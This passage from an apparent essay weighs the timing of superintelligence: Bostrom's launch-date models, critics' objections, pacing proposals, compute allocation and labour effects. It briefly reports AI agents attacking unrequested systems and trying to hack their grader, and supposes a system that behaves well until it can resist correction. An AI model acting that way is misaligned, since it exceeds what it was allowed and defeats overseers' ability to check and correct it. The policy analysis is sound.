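| 3% rate, life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% rate, life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 3% rate, life twice as good, later years worth less | 8.4 years | 21% |

### Capability first, then a pause

Safety research is unlikely to advance at a steady rate. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers must work with weaker systems and with theory. Once it exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall" that gradually runs out. In his first scenario, the system exists today, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and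 2% a year from then on.

In this scenario, if launching at once would carry a 1% risk, it is best not to pause. At 5% the best pause is 3.6 months. At 20% or 50% it is 1.3 years, which roughly halves the risk, and at 80% or more it is 6.3 years.

Bostrom's assumptions determine how long these pauses last. He assumes that progress slows after 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years, and those are the points when it becomes best to launch. If the 25% stage lasted four years instead of one, a world facing a 50% risk should pause for about four years. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends on the windfall being brief. Bostrom expects it to be brief because researchers will try the most promising ideas first, but he has no measurements of how long it would last.

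He then lets the decision-maker speed up the earlier stage too. Suppose a capable system would normally arrive in ten years, with the risk falling by 5% a year in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50%, the best plan for people now alive is to skip the ten years if they can, then pause for 1.3 years to study the system. As many people die during a year of waiting for the system as during a year of studying it, but waiting reduces the risk much less.

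This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But the hurried route ends with a launch at a 26% risk of catastrophe, while taking the full ten years and then pausing lowers the risk to about 16%. On the impersonal view, that difference would matter far more than the ten years.

Bostrom thinks the date when capability arrives is harder to influence than the length of the pause. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

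The best length for a pause also depends on how many people die in the meantime. Weaker AI could make the world more dangerous before superintelligence arrives, for example by helping people build biological weapons. If that doubled the death rate, the best pause at a 20% risk would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months. If anti-ageing medicine came first and cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 years with a discount rate of 1.5%.

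People could act on a breakthrough before it arrived. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. They could then delay superintelligence for fifty years at a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait carries now. He thinks a rapid fall in deaths is unlikely, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach the whole world, but he doesn't estimate its probability. This omission matters because the harm from delay consists mostly of deaths that only superintelligence could prevent. Someone who expects ordinary medicine to defeat ageing within thirty years should be willing to wait much longer than most of his tables imply.

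### Launching on evidence

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven levels from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a new safety test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk, so a system with an 80% risk passes 20% of the time.

If a system is equally likely to be the safer or the more dangerous of the two, a single pass raises the chance that it is the safer one to 83%. But the tests are poor at distinguishing between similar levels of risk. If the two possibilities were a 10% risk and a 20% risk, a pass would raise that chance only from 50% to 53%.

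When tests are available, the best plan is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails. In one scenario, this delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and cuts the average risk from 23% to 21%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and slightly raises the risk. Expected benefit rises in all eight scenarios, but always by less than 4%, partly because Bostrom assumes weak and infrequent tests. The plan has no benefit if a company has already decided to launch whatever the tests find.

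### Who should want to hurry

The cost of delay differs greatly from person to person. In the timing model's example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, and someone with sixty years left nearly thirteen years. People who are poor or in constant pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

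Many moral philosophers think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that giving this kind of priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have most reason to want one. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. They are younger on average, but they also die younger, so their lower average age doesn't give them more reason to wait.

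The old are less obviously badly off, since an 80-year-old has already lived longer than most people do. Bostrom rejects the idea that years already lived weaken a person's claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with the same genetic condition, which will kill both at 30, and a single dose of a treatment that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks they have equally strong claims to it, or that the 20-year-old's may be stronger.

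It may be better to compare whole lifespans. By that measure, people now around 80 are the worst off in rich countries, because the young can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already outlived almost everyone. This again gives extra weight to older people and favours speed. In poor countries, high infant mortality complicates the comparison, and Bostrom leaves the result open.

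All of this ranks people by how they would fare without superintelligence. If priority instead went to whoever ends up worst off, the strongest claim might belong to a five-year-old killed by a failed launch, which could favour waiting.

### Is seventy years enough?

Bostrom also considers what he calls the "full cup" view. On this view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living far beyond that makes a person little better off, just as pouring more water into a full cup adds nothing. If this view is right, the best launch date is much later, because most of the 1,400 years lose their value while people who are still young stand to lose a great deal from a failed launch.

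A healthy 30-year-old is nearly certain to reach seventy even without superintelligence. If years after seventy add nothing, superintelligence can benefit this person only by making the next forty years better. If it makes them twice as good, the go/no-go threshold is 50%, compared with almost 99% when all 1,400 years count. If it makes them only a tenth better, the threshold is 9%. For anyone who sees no value in years after seventy, the case for haste depends almost entirely on how much abundance could improve an ordinary lifespan.

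Bostrom sees no reason why life should stop being valuable at seventy for people whose health is restored and whose friends are also still alive. Extra years may seem to add little now because they often bring illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, but he thinks it is a mistake to treat these hardships as inherent to old age.

He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. The people who made decisions on their behalf underestimated how much they wanted to live. Patients who survived another year were then willing to give up even less time.

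This is good evidence that people still want more life at eighty, even when they are in hospital. It is much weaker evidence about what they would want at nine hundred, an age nobody has reached. A person could agree with Bostrom that seventy years is too short and still think that two or three centuries would be plenty.

### Is a 97% risk acceptable?

Bostrom notes that his figure for the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader on the forum LessWrong gave the example of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years. In the go/no-go model, this is as good as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would find the certain deaths monstrous, yet for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the first launch is better because the survivors could have children.

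Bostrom replied that 97% is the level of risk at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and that calling such a risk acceptable would be highly misleading. He built the other models because the simple one leaves out fairness and the falling value of extra years. He added that there may be a moral difference between setting out to kill people and allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same.

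The reply is right about what the simple model claims, but the reader also pointed out that the later models still allow a launch at high risk. In the basic timing model, a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year is still 32% at launch. Counting expected years of life also doesn't distinguish a gamble that everyone shares from a sacrifice of some people for others, and the refinements described so far mostly leave that unchanged.

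Haggstrom makes a broader complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks readers will take away a case for speed, and that Bostrom has left himself room to answer objections by saying he was only exploring one moral view. Haggstrom wants him to take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the interests of future generations for later. He also worries that it will encourage AI executives such as Amodei to press ahead. He objects in particular to the result that immediate launch is sometimes the best choice even at a 95% risk. The basic model gives this result only if waiting brings no safety progress, and a 3% discount rate changes the answer to never launching.

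In the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not defend this moral stance as correct, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. When a critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely as support for acceleration, he agreed that this was plausible. The version on his website makes such quotation easier by saying it "becomes clear" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the forum version says it "becomes plausible". The forum wording is easier to defend because the result holds in the models only under particular assumptions about risk and medicine.

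Haggstrom's other main objection is that nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't require everyone to agree, since that would amount to a ban. The objection applies to Bostrom's own comparison with surgery, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are. Bostrom replies that people can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. That is fair, but even a perfect calculation of the best date for superintelligence would not give a company the right to act on it.

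### Children, and people not yet born

Most people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. An old woman who would gain from an immediate launch may prefer a delay for the sake of her grandchildren, who are young enough to wait. Bostrom answers that her grandchildren may also want a quicker launch so that she lives to see it, and he expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

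Bostrom's answer works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover grandchildren not yet born or the wish that humanity should continue. Haggstrom says he cares about future generations and that the analysis doesn't account for this. Bostrom accepts that people have such wishes, but says they belong in the separate study of existential risk that he has put off.

Leaving out people not yet born has strange results. Suppose a medieval king had owned a potion with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of killing everyone. Under the go/no-go test, his subjects should have drunk it. If they had, almost certainly nobody alive today would have been born. A critic of the paper made the general objection that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

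People disagree about how strong the concern for posterity is. One side points to falling birth rates and to governments that spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. The other side points out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified to learn that everyone had become infertile, even if all those now alive lived happily. Both sides may be right, since a person can care much less about the unborn than about her own parents and still be appalled at the thought of being in the last generation.

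Even a modest concern for humanity's survival can greatly lengthen the wait people would accept. In the earlier example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make that survival more likely could wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%. The wait can double because the formula's date is only slightly better for people alive today than much later dates.

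### Does the case for delay need future people?

Some defenders of faster AI argue that delay is mainly harmful if only people alive today are considered. By this argument, anyone who puts the risk of extinction below about 15% should want AI sooner.

In the timing model, a low starting risk does not by itself justify launching now, because the decision also depends on how much a year of waiting would reduce that risk. Someone who counts only people alive today and puts the risk at 10% should still wait if safety work is cutting it by more than about 20% a year. That threshold assumes a death rate of 2.5%, and it falls to about 8% if the death rate is 1%.

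At today's death rate, and for risks that are not very high, a year's delay benefits the living if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. That threshold is about seven million times higher than the one part in a billion that is enough on the impersonal view. A one-year pause that cut the risk from 10% to 8% would easily meet it. A fifty-year pause could hardly ever benefit people alive today, because most of them would die before it ended. Defenders of speed are therefore right that very long pauses, and pauses that make little difference to safety, can't be justified without some concern for people who don't yet exist.

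### What people say they want

If most people shared the priorities in Bostrom's models and believed that superintelligence could soon end ageing at little risk, they should want AI to develop faster, but few Americans do. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults in late September 2026, in which 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but 54% of Republicans also said "too fast". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

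The survey had no questions about living longer or the chance of extinction. Some respondents may have answered "too fast" because they were worried about jobs, and those who had never heard that AI might cure ageing were not rejecting that benefit. Bostrom also notes that people's stated preferences can differ from what would serve them best, because they may judge the risks differently, care about other people, or misunderstand their own interests. Wanting slower progress can even be consistent with his models, in which waiting for years is better when the risk is high and safety work is reducing it quickly.

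A survey of one country cannot establish the worldwide majority consent that Haggstrom asks for, but this result makes it hard to argue that Americans have tacitly agreed to a faster race. Haggstrom predicts that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for the chance to live to 1,000. A survey could test this guess by asking people to choose between launching now at a 50% risk, waiting nine years for a 19% risk, and never launching.

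## How extra time can make the technology safer

Bostrom's timing model assumes that safety research steadily lowers the risk of a launch. If nobody did that research or learned anything from weaker systems, the risk would be as high after nine years of waiting as it was at the start. Extra time makes the technology safer only if people use it to find and fix dangers faster than other dangers build up.

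### When another year is worth it

Suppose the aim is to maximise the chance that humanity reaches a good long-term future. Launching superintelligence in year t would cause an existential catastrophe with probability x(t). Until then, threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics add a background existential risk of b a year, which a successful launch would end. The chance of coming through both dangers is

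e^(−bt) × (1 − x(t)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. A slightly longer wait raises the product as long as

yearly fall in x > b × (1 − x).

So people should keep waiting as long as another year reduces launch risk by more than it adds in background risk. The factor (1 − x) appears because a background disaster makes no difference if the launch would have failed anyway. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) credits this condition to Binder (2021) and Bostrom.

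If the launch risk x falls by a constant share each year, at the rate r of Bostrom's timing model, the best time to launch is when x has fallen to b/(b + r), where b is the yearly background risk of other disasters. For example, if x starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105. With an illustrative background risk of 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when x reaches 0.94%, after about 29 years. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 96%, even though there is a 3% chance that some other disaster strikes first. Most of the gain comes in the first ten years, which bring the chance to 92%, while the last nine years add less than one percentage point.

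If safety research achieved nothing, waiting the same 29 years would lower the chance of a good outcome from 80% to under 78%. With these numbers, waiting is worthwhile only if research cuts the launch risk by at least 0.4% of its current level each year.

If the risk is still 20% and yearly progress still 10%, but the harm of waiting is measured by today's ordinary deaths, Bostrom's formula for people now alive gives a wait of about eight months. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year. Someone who favours eight months and someone who favours 29 years could therefore agree on every technical fact about AI. They differ over the harm of waiting a year, which the first measures by those deaths and the second by a 0.1% chance of losing the whole future.

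They may also disagree about ordinary facts. The eight-month figure depends on that high death rate, and at the more realistic 1% it becomes 8.6 years. The 29-year figure also depends on the background risk, falling to about eight years if that risk is 1% a year and rising to about 51 if it is 0.01%.

### What the time is for

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei writes that proposals to slow AI made little sense in 2023 because nobody had a good plan for the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their dangers was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong. He believes companies could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used that time to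 work on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend).

In June, Amodei had asked only for compulsory testing by outside experts and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. He gives two reasons for going further. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

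Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In November, Amodei proposed that legislation should also include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

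In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei does not really argue for his claim that competent and moderately cautious companies can make the risks very small. This is a dispute about r in the waiting rule. A year or two may be enough if careful engineering can deal with the main danger, but x could hardly change in that time if the main danger is a scientific problem that nobody yet knows how to approach.

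### Four ways to slow down

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, objects that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. Some detailed proposals do exist. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out four options for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their most capable models. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power, or compute, on serving customers.
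- Companies devote minimum shares of compute to customers and to safety research, for example 70% and 25%.
- Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Companies must keep the existential risk they create below a cap, such as 1% a month each, as judged by outside assessors.

Only the second option directly requires companies to use the extra time for research. Auditors may struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more powerful, so this option also requires companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company that used this compute for secret improvements would end up sharing them with its competitors.

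Lifland and colleagues think the risk cap would be the best option if done well, because it rewards companies for whatever reduces danger, but also the hardest to run. If three companies each stayed exactly at a cap of 1% a month for a year, the chance of catastrophe would be about 30%. The cap would therefore need to come down over time, or companies would need to stay well below it for most of the period.

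In November the same group published a more specific plan. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on the compute used to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosive acceleration of AI by about a year. They say this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up a more durable policy. The plan therefore uses the extra time mainly to reach an agreement, and less for safety research. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% to 19% of its compute. Most of the freed compute goes to serving customers, while other research rises only from 4% to 11%.

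Any such rule needs a reliable account of how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes regular audited reports as the first step.

### Waiting for a milestone

A delay can also last until developers meet a safety goal, rather than until a set date. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that companies adopt common limits on their models and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He would base the limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

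A milestone rules out the worst use of a pause, in which nobody learns anything and development resumes as before. But it leaves the length of the delay open, and it works only if the companies measure the right thing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training. Much of a model's ability now comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for solving problems and behaving well.

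*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, adds that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and allowed o3, the more capable model.

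Companies could also raise a model's pre-training loss without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would understate its ability. They still think a limit on loss would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals.

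Kaplan's third worry is how companies would spend the time. If a limit applied only to the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that behave in unintended ways. They could also work on better training methods and use them as soon as the limit ended. Besides loss, he would therefore track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

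### Three uses of compute

Gan's paper gives the most detailed model of how a delay might improve safety. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. A company starts by using 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research, and its total compute doubles every six months.

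Gan measures danger by its hazard, meaning the chance per month of an irreversible loss of control, given that it has not happened yet. It combines state risk from the models in use with step risk from training stronger ones. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces both:

hazard = (state risk + step risk × pace of advance) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. If S doesn't grow, slowing down increases the total danger, because the world is exposed to the state risk for more months and still takes every step. In the basic version, knowledge gained from today's models protects people equally well from later ones, so the earliest research protects people for the longest time.

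A regulator then promises to keep the total hazard below 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents a rival who would need about a year to catch up.

These promises can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state risk alone would be about 57 times the ceiling, so it would have to be halved nearly six times. If a company used all its compute for safety research, and the research were as productive as in Gan's central estimate, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them together about 17. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. But if the research were only half as productive, the halvings would take more than 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises.

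Gan's proposed solution depends on the growth of compute. For the first year, the company puts everything into safety research and does not advance capability. Its compute quadruples in that time, so it can then repeat its original 18-month development path with one eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the other seven eighths into safety. Every level of capability arrives exactly a year late. This keeps both promises as long as research is at least 69% as productive as estimated. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. The comparison slightly favours full speed because the 75% figure assumes research is as productive as estimated.

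Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI services over five years. The whole loss would fall in the first 30 months, when they would have no service. A government that tried to switch off AI for every hospital, bank and software firm for that long would probably lose power before the end. If research is as productive as Gan estimates, seven and a half months of learning would be enough, and the loss would be 4.1%.

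### Safety research without a delay

Companies can also expand safety research without slowing down, by taking compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that this could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is lower, while every new capability arrives on time. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months. Among the rules Gan tests with the same loss of services, those that also slow capability research reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

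Using compute differently may provide part of what people hope to gain from a slower transition. But the remaining 51% is far worse than the 8% that a year's delay and a much larger sacrifice by customers achieve together.

Whether the extra compute for safety should come from serving customers depends on how a company already divides its compute. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading AI company, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Under the model, it is better for a company like that to take the extra safety compute from capability research.

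In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In 2024 a group of leading researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

### Learn first or build first?

Bostrom would build a capable system quickly and then pause. In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start, when a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

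The reasoning follows the same waiting rule as before. A month of pause is worth

(knowledge gained) × (danger still ahead) − (danger of standing still).

At the start, the existing model is fairly harmless and nearly all the danger lies ahead. In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. At the usual rate of safety research, pausing for an extra month starts to do more harm than good just before month 16. By then the model in use is so dangerous that pausing with it adds more risk than the research can remove.

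How fast the company learns during the pause also depends on how it uses its compute. If it sends all its compute to customers, as in the first option of Lifland and colleagues, Gan assumes it learns at half the usual speed, from watching its models in use. If it instead moves the compute from capability research to safety, it learns at more than four times that speed.

Gan changes two assumptions to see when Bostrom's order would be better. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, the best date to start the pause does not change. If instead half of all safety knowledge stops being useful as models grow stronger, the best start moves only to month two. With both changes, the best start is a little after month nine, and the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

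The disagreement is therefore about whether lessons from weaker models still hold for stronger ones, and how much easier the research becomes. Amodei claims, through his comparison with bacteria, that early lessons mostly did not carry over in 2023. He may be right about that year but wrong to assume that what researchers learn in 2027 will apply to a superintelligence. In these scenarios, at least, the harm from pausing too late can outweigh the small loss from pausing a few months too early.

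### How productive is safety research?

All of Gan's results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which Gan says nobody has measured. The central estimate is that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later danger. It is based on figures from forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who guessed that the chance of catastrophe would be 75% at full speed and about 40% under a strict system of risk caps. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive research must be to account for the difference.

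The results are sensitive to the forecasters' guess. If they had put the second figure at 60% instead of 40%, which is also plausible, the same equations would give a productivity of about 3.6% a month. A company that used all its compute for safety would then need more than 31 months to bring the final model below the ceiling. It has only 30, so an outcome that was guaranteed under the original guess would become impossible.

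The 75% is also much higher than most estimates. Gan mentions a forecasting group that put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5% to 10%. A lower figure reduces the benefit of the delay, since a year's pause cannot remove 60 percentage points of risk if the total risk is only 10%. It does not change how productive research has to be, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion.

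A removal rate of 8.3% a month comes to about 64% a year, far faster than the 10% in the earlier example. Applying both rates to a 20% starting risk shows how much depends on which is nearer the truth:

| Cost of a year's wait | Best wait if risk falls 10% a year | Best wait if risk falls 64% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Background existential risk of 0.1% | 29 years | 5.2 years |
| Ordinary deaths, at 1% a year | 8.6 years | 3.0 years |
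| Ordinary deaths, at 2.5% a year | 8 months | 2.1 years |

People who care about the far future and people who care only about those now alive want to wait for very different lengths of time if safety research progresses at the slower rate, but both groups want to wait between two and five years if it progresses at the faster rate. Good evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore settle much of what looks like a dispute about values.

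The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect. Amodei's view that current models make the research far more productive is an informed opinion from someone who runs an AI company, but he gives no rate. Kaplan reports more concretely that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic rewards, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A few extra months would allow work such as checking these environments, but the evidence doesn't show how much repairing them would lower the chance of a catastrophe.

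Companies have begun to publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. These figures describe the effort and the speed of development, but safety gained is harder to measure directly. The catastrophe in question has never happened, so researchers have to rely on tests and smaller failures that may or may not resemble it. Some safety research also makes models more capable, which offsets part of the time it gains.

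### Finding out whether the technology is dangerous

Waiting can help even if nobody makes the technology safer, because people may find out how dangerous it is. Suppose a new system is equally likely to bring a benefit worth 10 or a harm worth 15, and that nobody can withdraw it once it is in general use. Deploying it today is worth −2.5 on average, so refusing it is better. If a year's wait would reveal which kind of system it is, people could deploy it only if it is beneficial. Waiting would then be worth 5 on average, minus whatever is lost by the delay.

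Economists disagree about whether this favours going slowly, and the answer depends on how people learn about a technology's harms. In a 2024 model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, people learn as time passes, so society should adopt the technology gradually. In a 2025 model by Joshua Gans, they learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both faults that wider use reveals and faults that take time to appear. For example, a hospital group might want an AI system to choose drug doses. Some faults will appear only when the system is used on unusual patients, so the group has to use it widely to find them. Others, such as slow damage to the kidneys, will appear only after months, however many patients there are. Using the system everywhere at once risks a great deal of harm before anyone notices the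 slow damage, but keeping it in one ward for years would miss the unusual patients.

Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator overseeing a company that may know more about the technology than the regulator does. The company also cares less than society about harms, or gains more from success. They prove that the regulator's best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology may expand in each period. The regulator bases the cap on how fast it would go if it ran the company itself with only its own information, and revises the cap as evidence comes in. For example, it might allow the technology in ten hospital wards in the first year, fifty in the second if nothing has gone wrong, and no further growth if patients start to fall ill.

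The rule works even when the regulator knows less than the company, because the company remains free to go more slowly than the limit. If a company is more eager to expand than society is, it will hold back only when it sees a good reason to, perhaps private evidence of danger. Its caution then benefits everyone. A tax or penalty below the limit could interfere with that choice.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules that give this protection, the adaptive limit is the only one a regulator will still want to enforce later. This matters because companies may ignore a limit that they expect the government to abandon. The same result holds if researchers can gradually make a dangerous technology safe, provided that this is no easier once the technology is widely used. The argument for a speed limit therefore applies both to learning about harms and to repairing them.

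Their model has one company and a regulator who can enforce the cap, which leaves out most of the politics of AI. The regulator can also adjust the cap only in response to dangers that show up in time. The agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident misbehaved while they were still too weak to do much damage, and Amodei took the incident as a reason to slow down. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to resist correction would give no such warning, and each year of good behaviour would be a reason to raise the cap.

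## Time for workers, institutions and moral judgement to adapt

Even if safety research succeeds completely and nobody ever loses control of an AI system, a fast transition could go badly for a payroll clerk whose skills lose their value within two years. It could also go badly for people born a century later, if a hurried government gave away the resources of the solar system on terms that nobody could change.

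For workers, the simplest argument for a slower pace is that normal turnover can absorb more of the job losses. Suppose an occupation employs a million people, and 30,000 of them retire or leave each year. If employers come to need 30% fewer workers over ten years, they can avoid dismissing anyone by not replacing those who leave. If the same change takes two years, departures cover only 60,000 of the 300,000 lost jobs, and employers have to dismiss 240,000 people.

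### Sixty years of nearly flat wages

The economic historian Robert Allen called the early decades of Britain's Industrial Revolution "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. In his 2009 paper of that name, Allen compared estimates of national output with an index of real wages, which measures what workers' pay could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Workers did eventually share in the gains, but only after a delay longer than most working lives.

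Allen used a model of the economy to explain the gap. New machines made capital more profitable, and capital was scarce, so most of the early gain went to its owners. They saved part of their profits and bought more machines. Wages began to rise quickly once capital per worker had caught up with the new techniques. Other historians dispute the size of the gap, and Gregory Clark's wage index shows faster growth before 1840 than the one Allen used.

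Even if Allen's figures are right, they do not show that slower invention would have helped. Britain's population roughly doubled in those sixty years, and without the new techniques the extra workers might have pushed wages down. But the episode does weaken one argument for haste, because if most of the early gains from AI also went to the owners of capital, delaying those gains by a few years would take little from everyone else.

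### Places that recovered and people who did not

US imports from China grew very quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, then levelled off around 2010. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used this surge to study how workers adjust when demand for their labour falls. They divided the country into 722 local labour markets and measured how far each had specialised in goods that China began to export. A furniture town, for example, was heavily exposed compared with a university town, which was hardly exposed at all. They used growth in China's exports of the same goods to other rich countries to separate the effects of Chinese competition from American causes of decline.

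*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) found that import competition cut the share of people working in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which was 55% of the total decline. About 86% of the loss appeared as a fall in overall employment, because few people found other work to replace the factory jobs. The damage was still visible nine years after the import surge ended, and it was worse in places with fewer graduates and a narrower range of industries.

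*Places versus People*, a 2025 paper by the same economists with Maggie Jones and Bradley Setzler, followed individual workers as well as places. After 2010 the number of jobs in the exposed areas more than recovered. But the new jobs, in fields such as health care, education and retail, went mostly to immigrants and to people who had been too young to work when the imports arrived. Former factory workers rarely moved into them and never fully regained their lost earnings.

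If places adjust mainly by replacing one generation of workers with the next, a pause of a year or two does little to help current workers. For a 45-year-old machinist to reach 65 before losing the job, the import surge would have had to be spread over about twenty years. One proposal for AI comes closer to that timescale. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Someone who is now 51 would then reach 65 before superintelligence arrived, though AI well short of superintelligence could replace them much sooner.

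AI may also affect workers differently from imports. Office workers are less concentrated in single-industry towns than factory workers, and more of them have degrees, which should make it easier for them to move. But a machinist who lost work to Chinese imports could in principle have become a bookkeeper, because Chinese factories were not competing for bookkeeping work. If AI becomes able to do most kinds of work, displaced workers will have fewer other jobs to move into.

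### The missing office jobs

The US evidence so far is mainly about hiring. *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had kept to its 2005–19 path (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the workers are missing because "they're not being hired in the first place".

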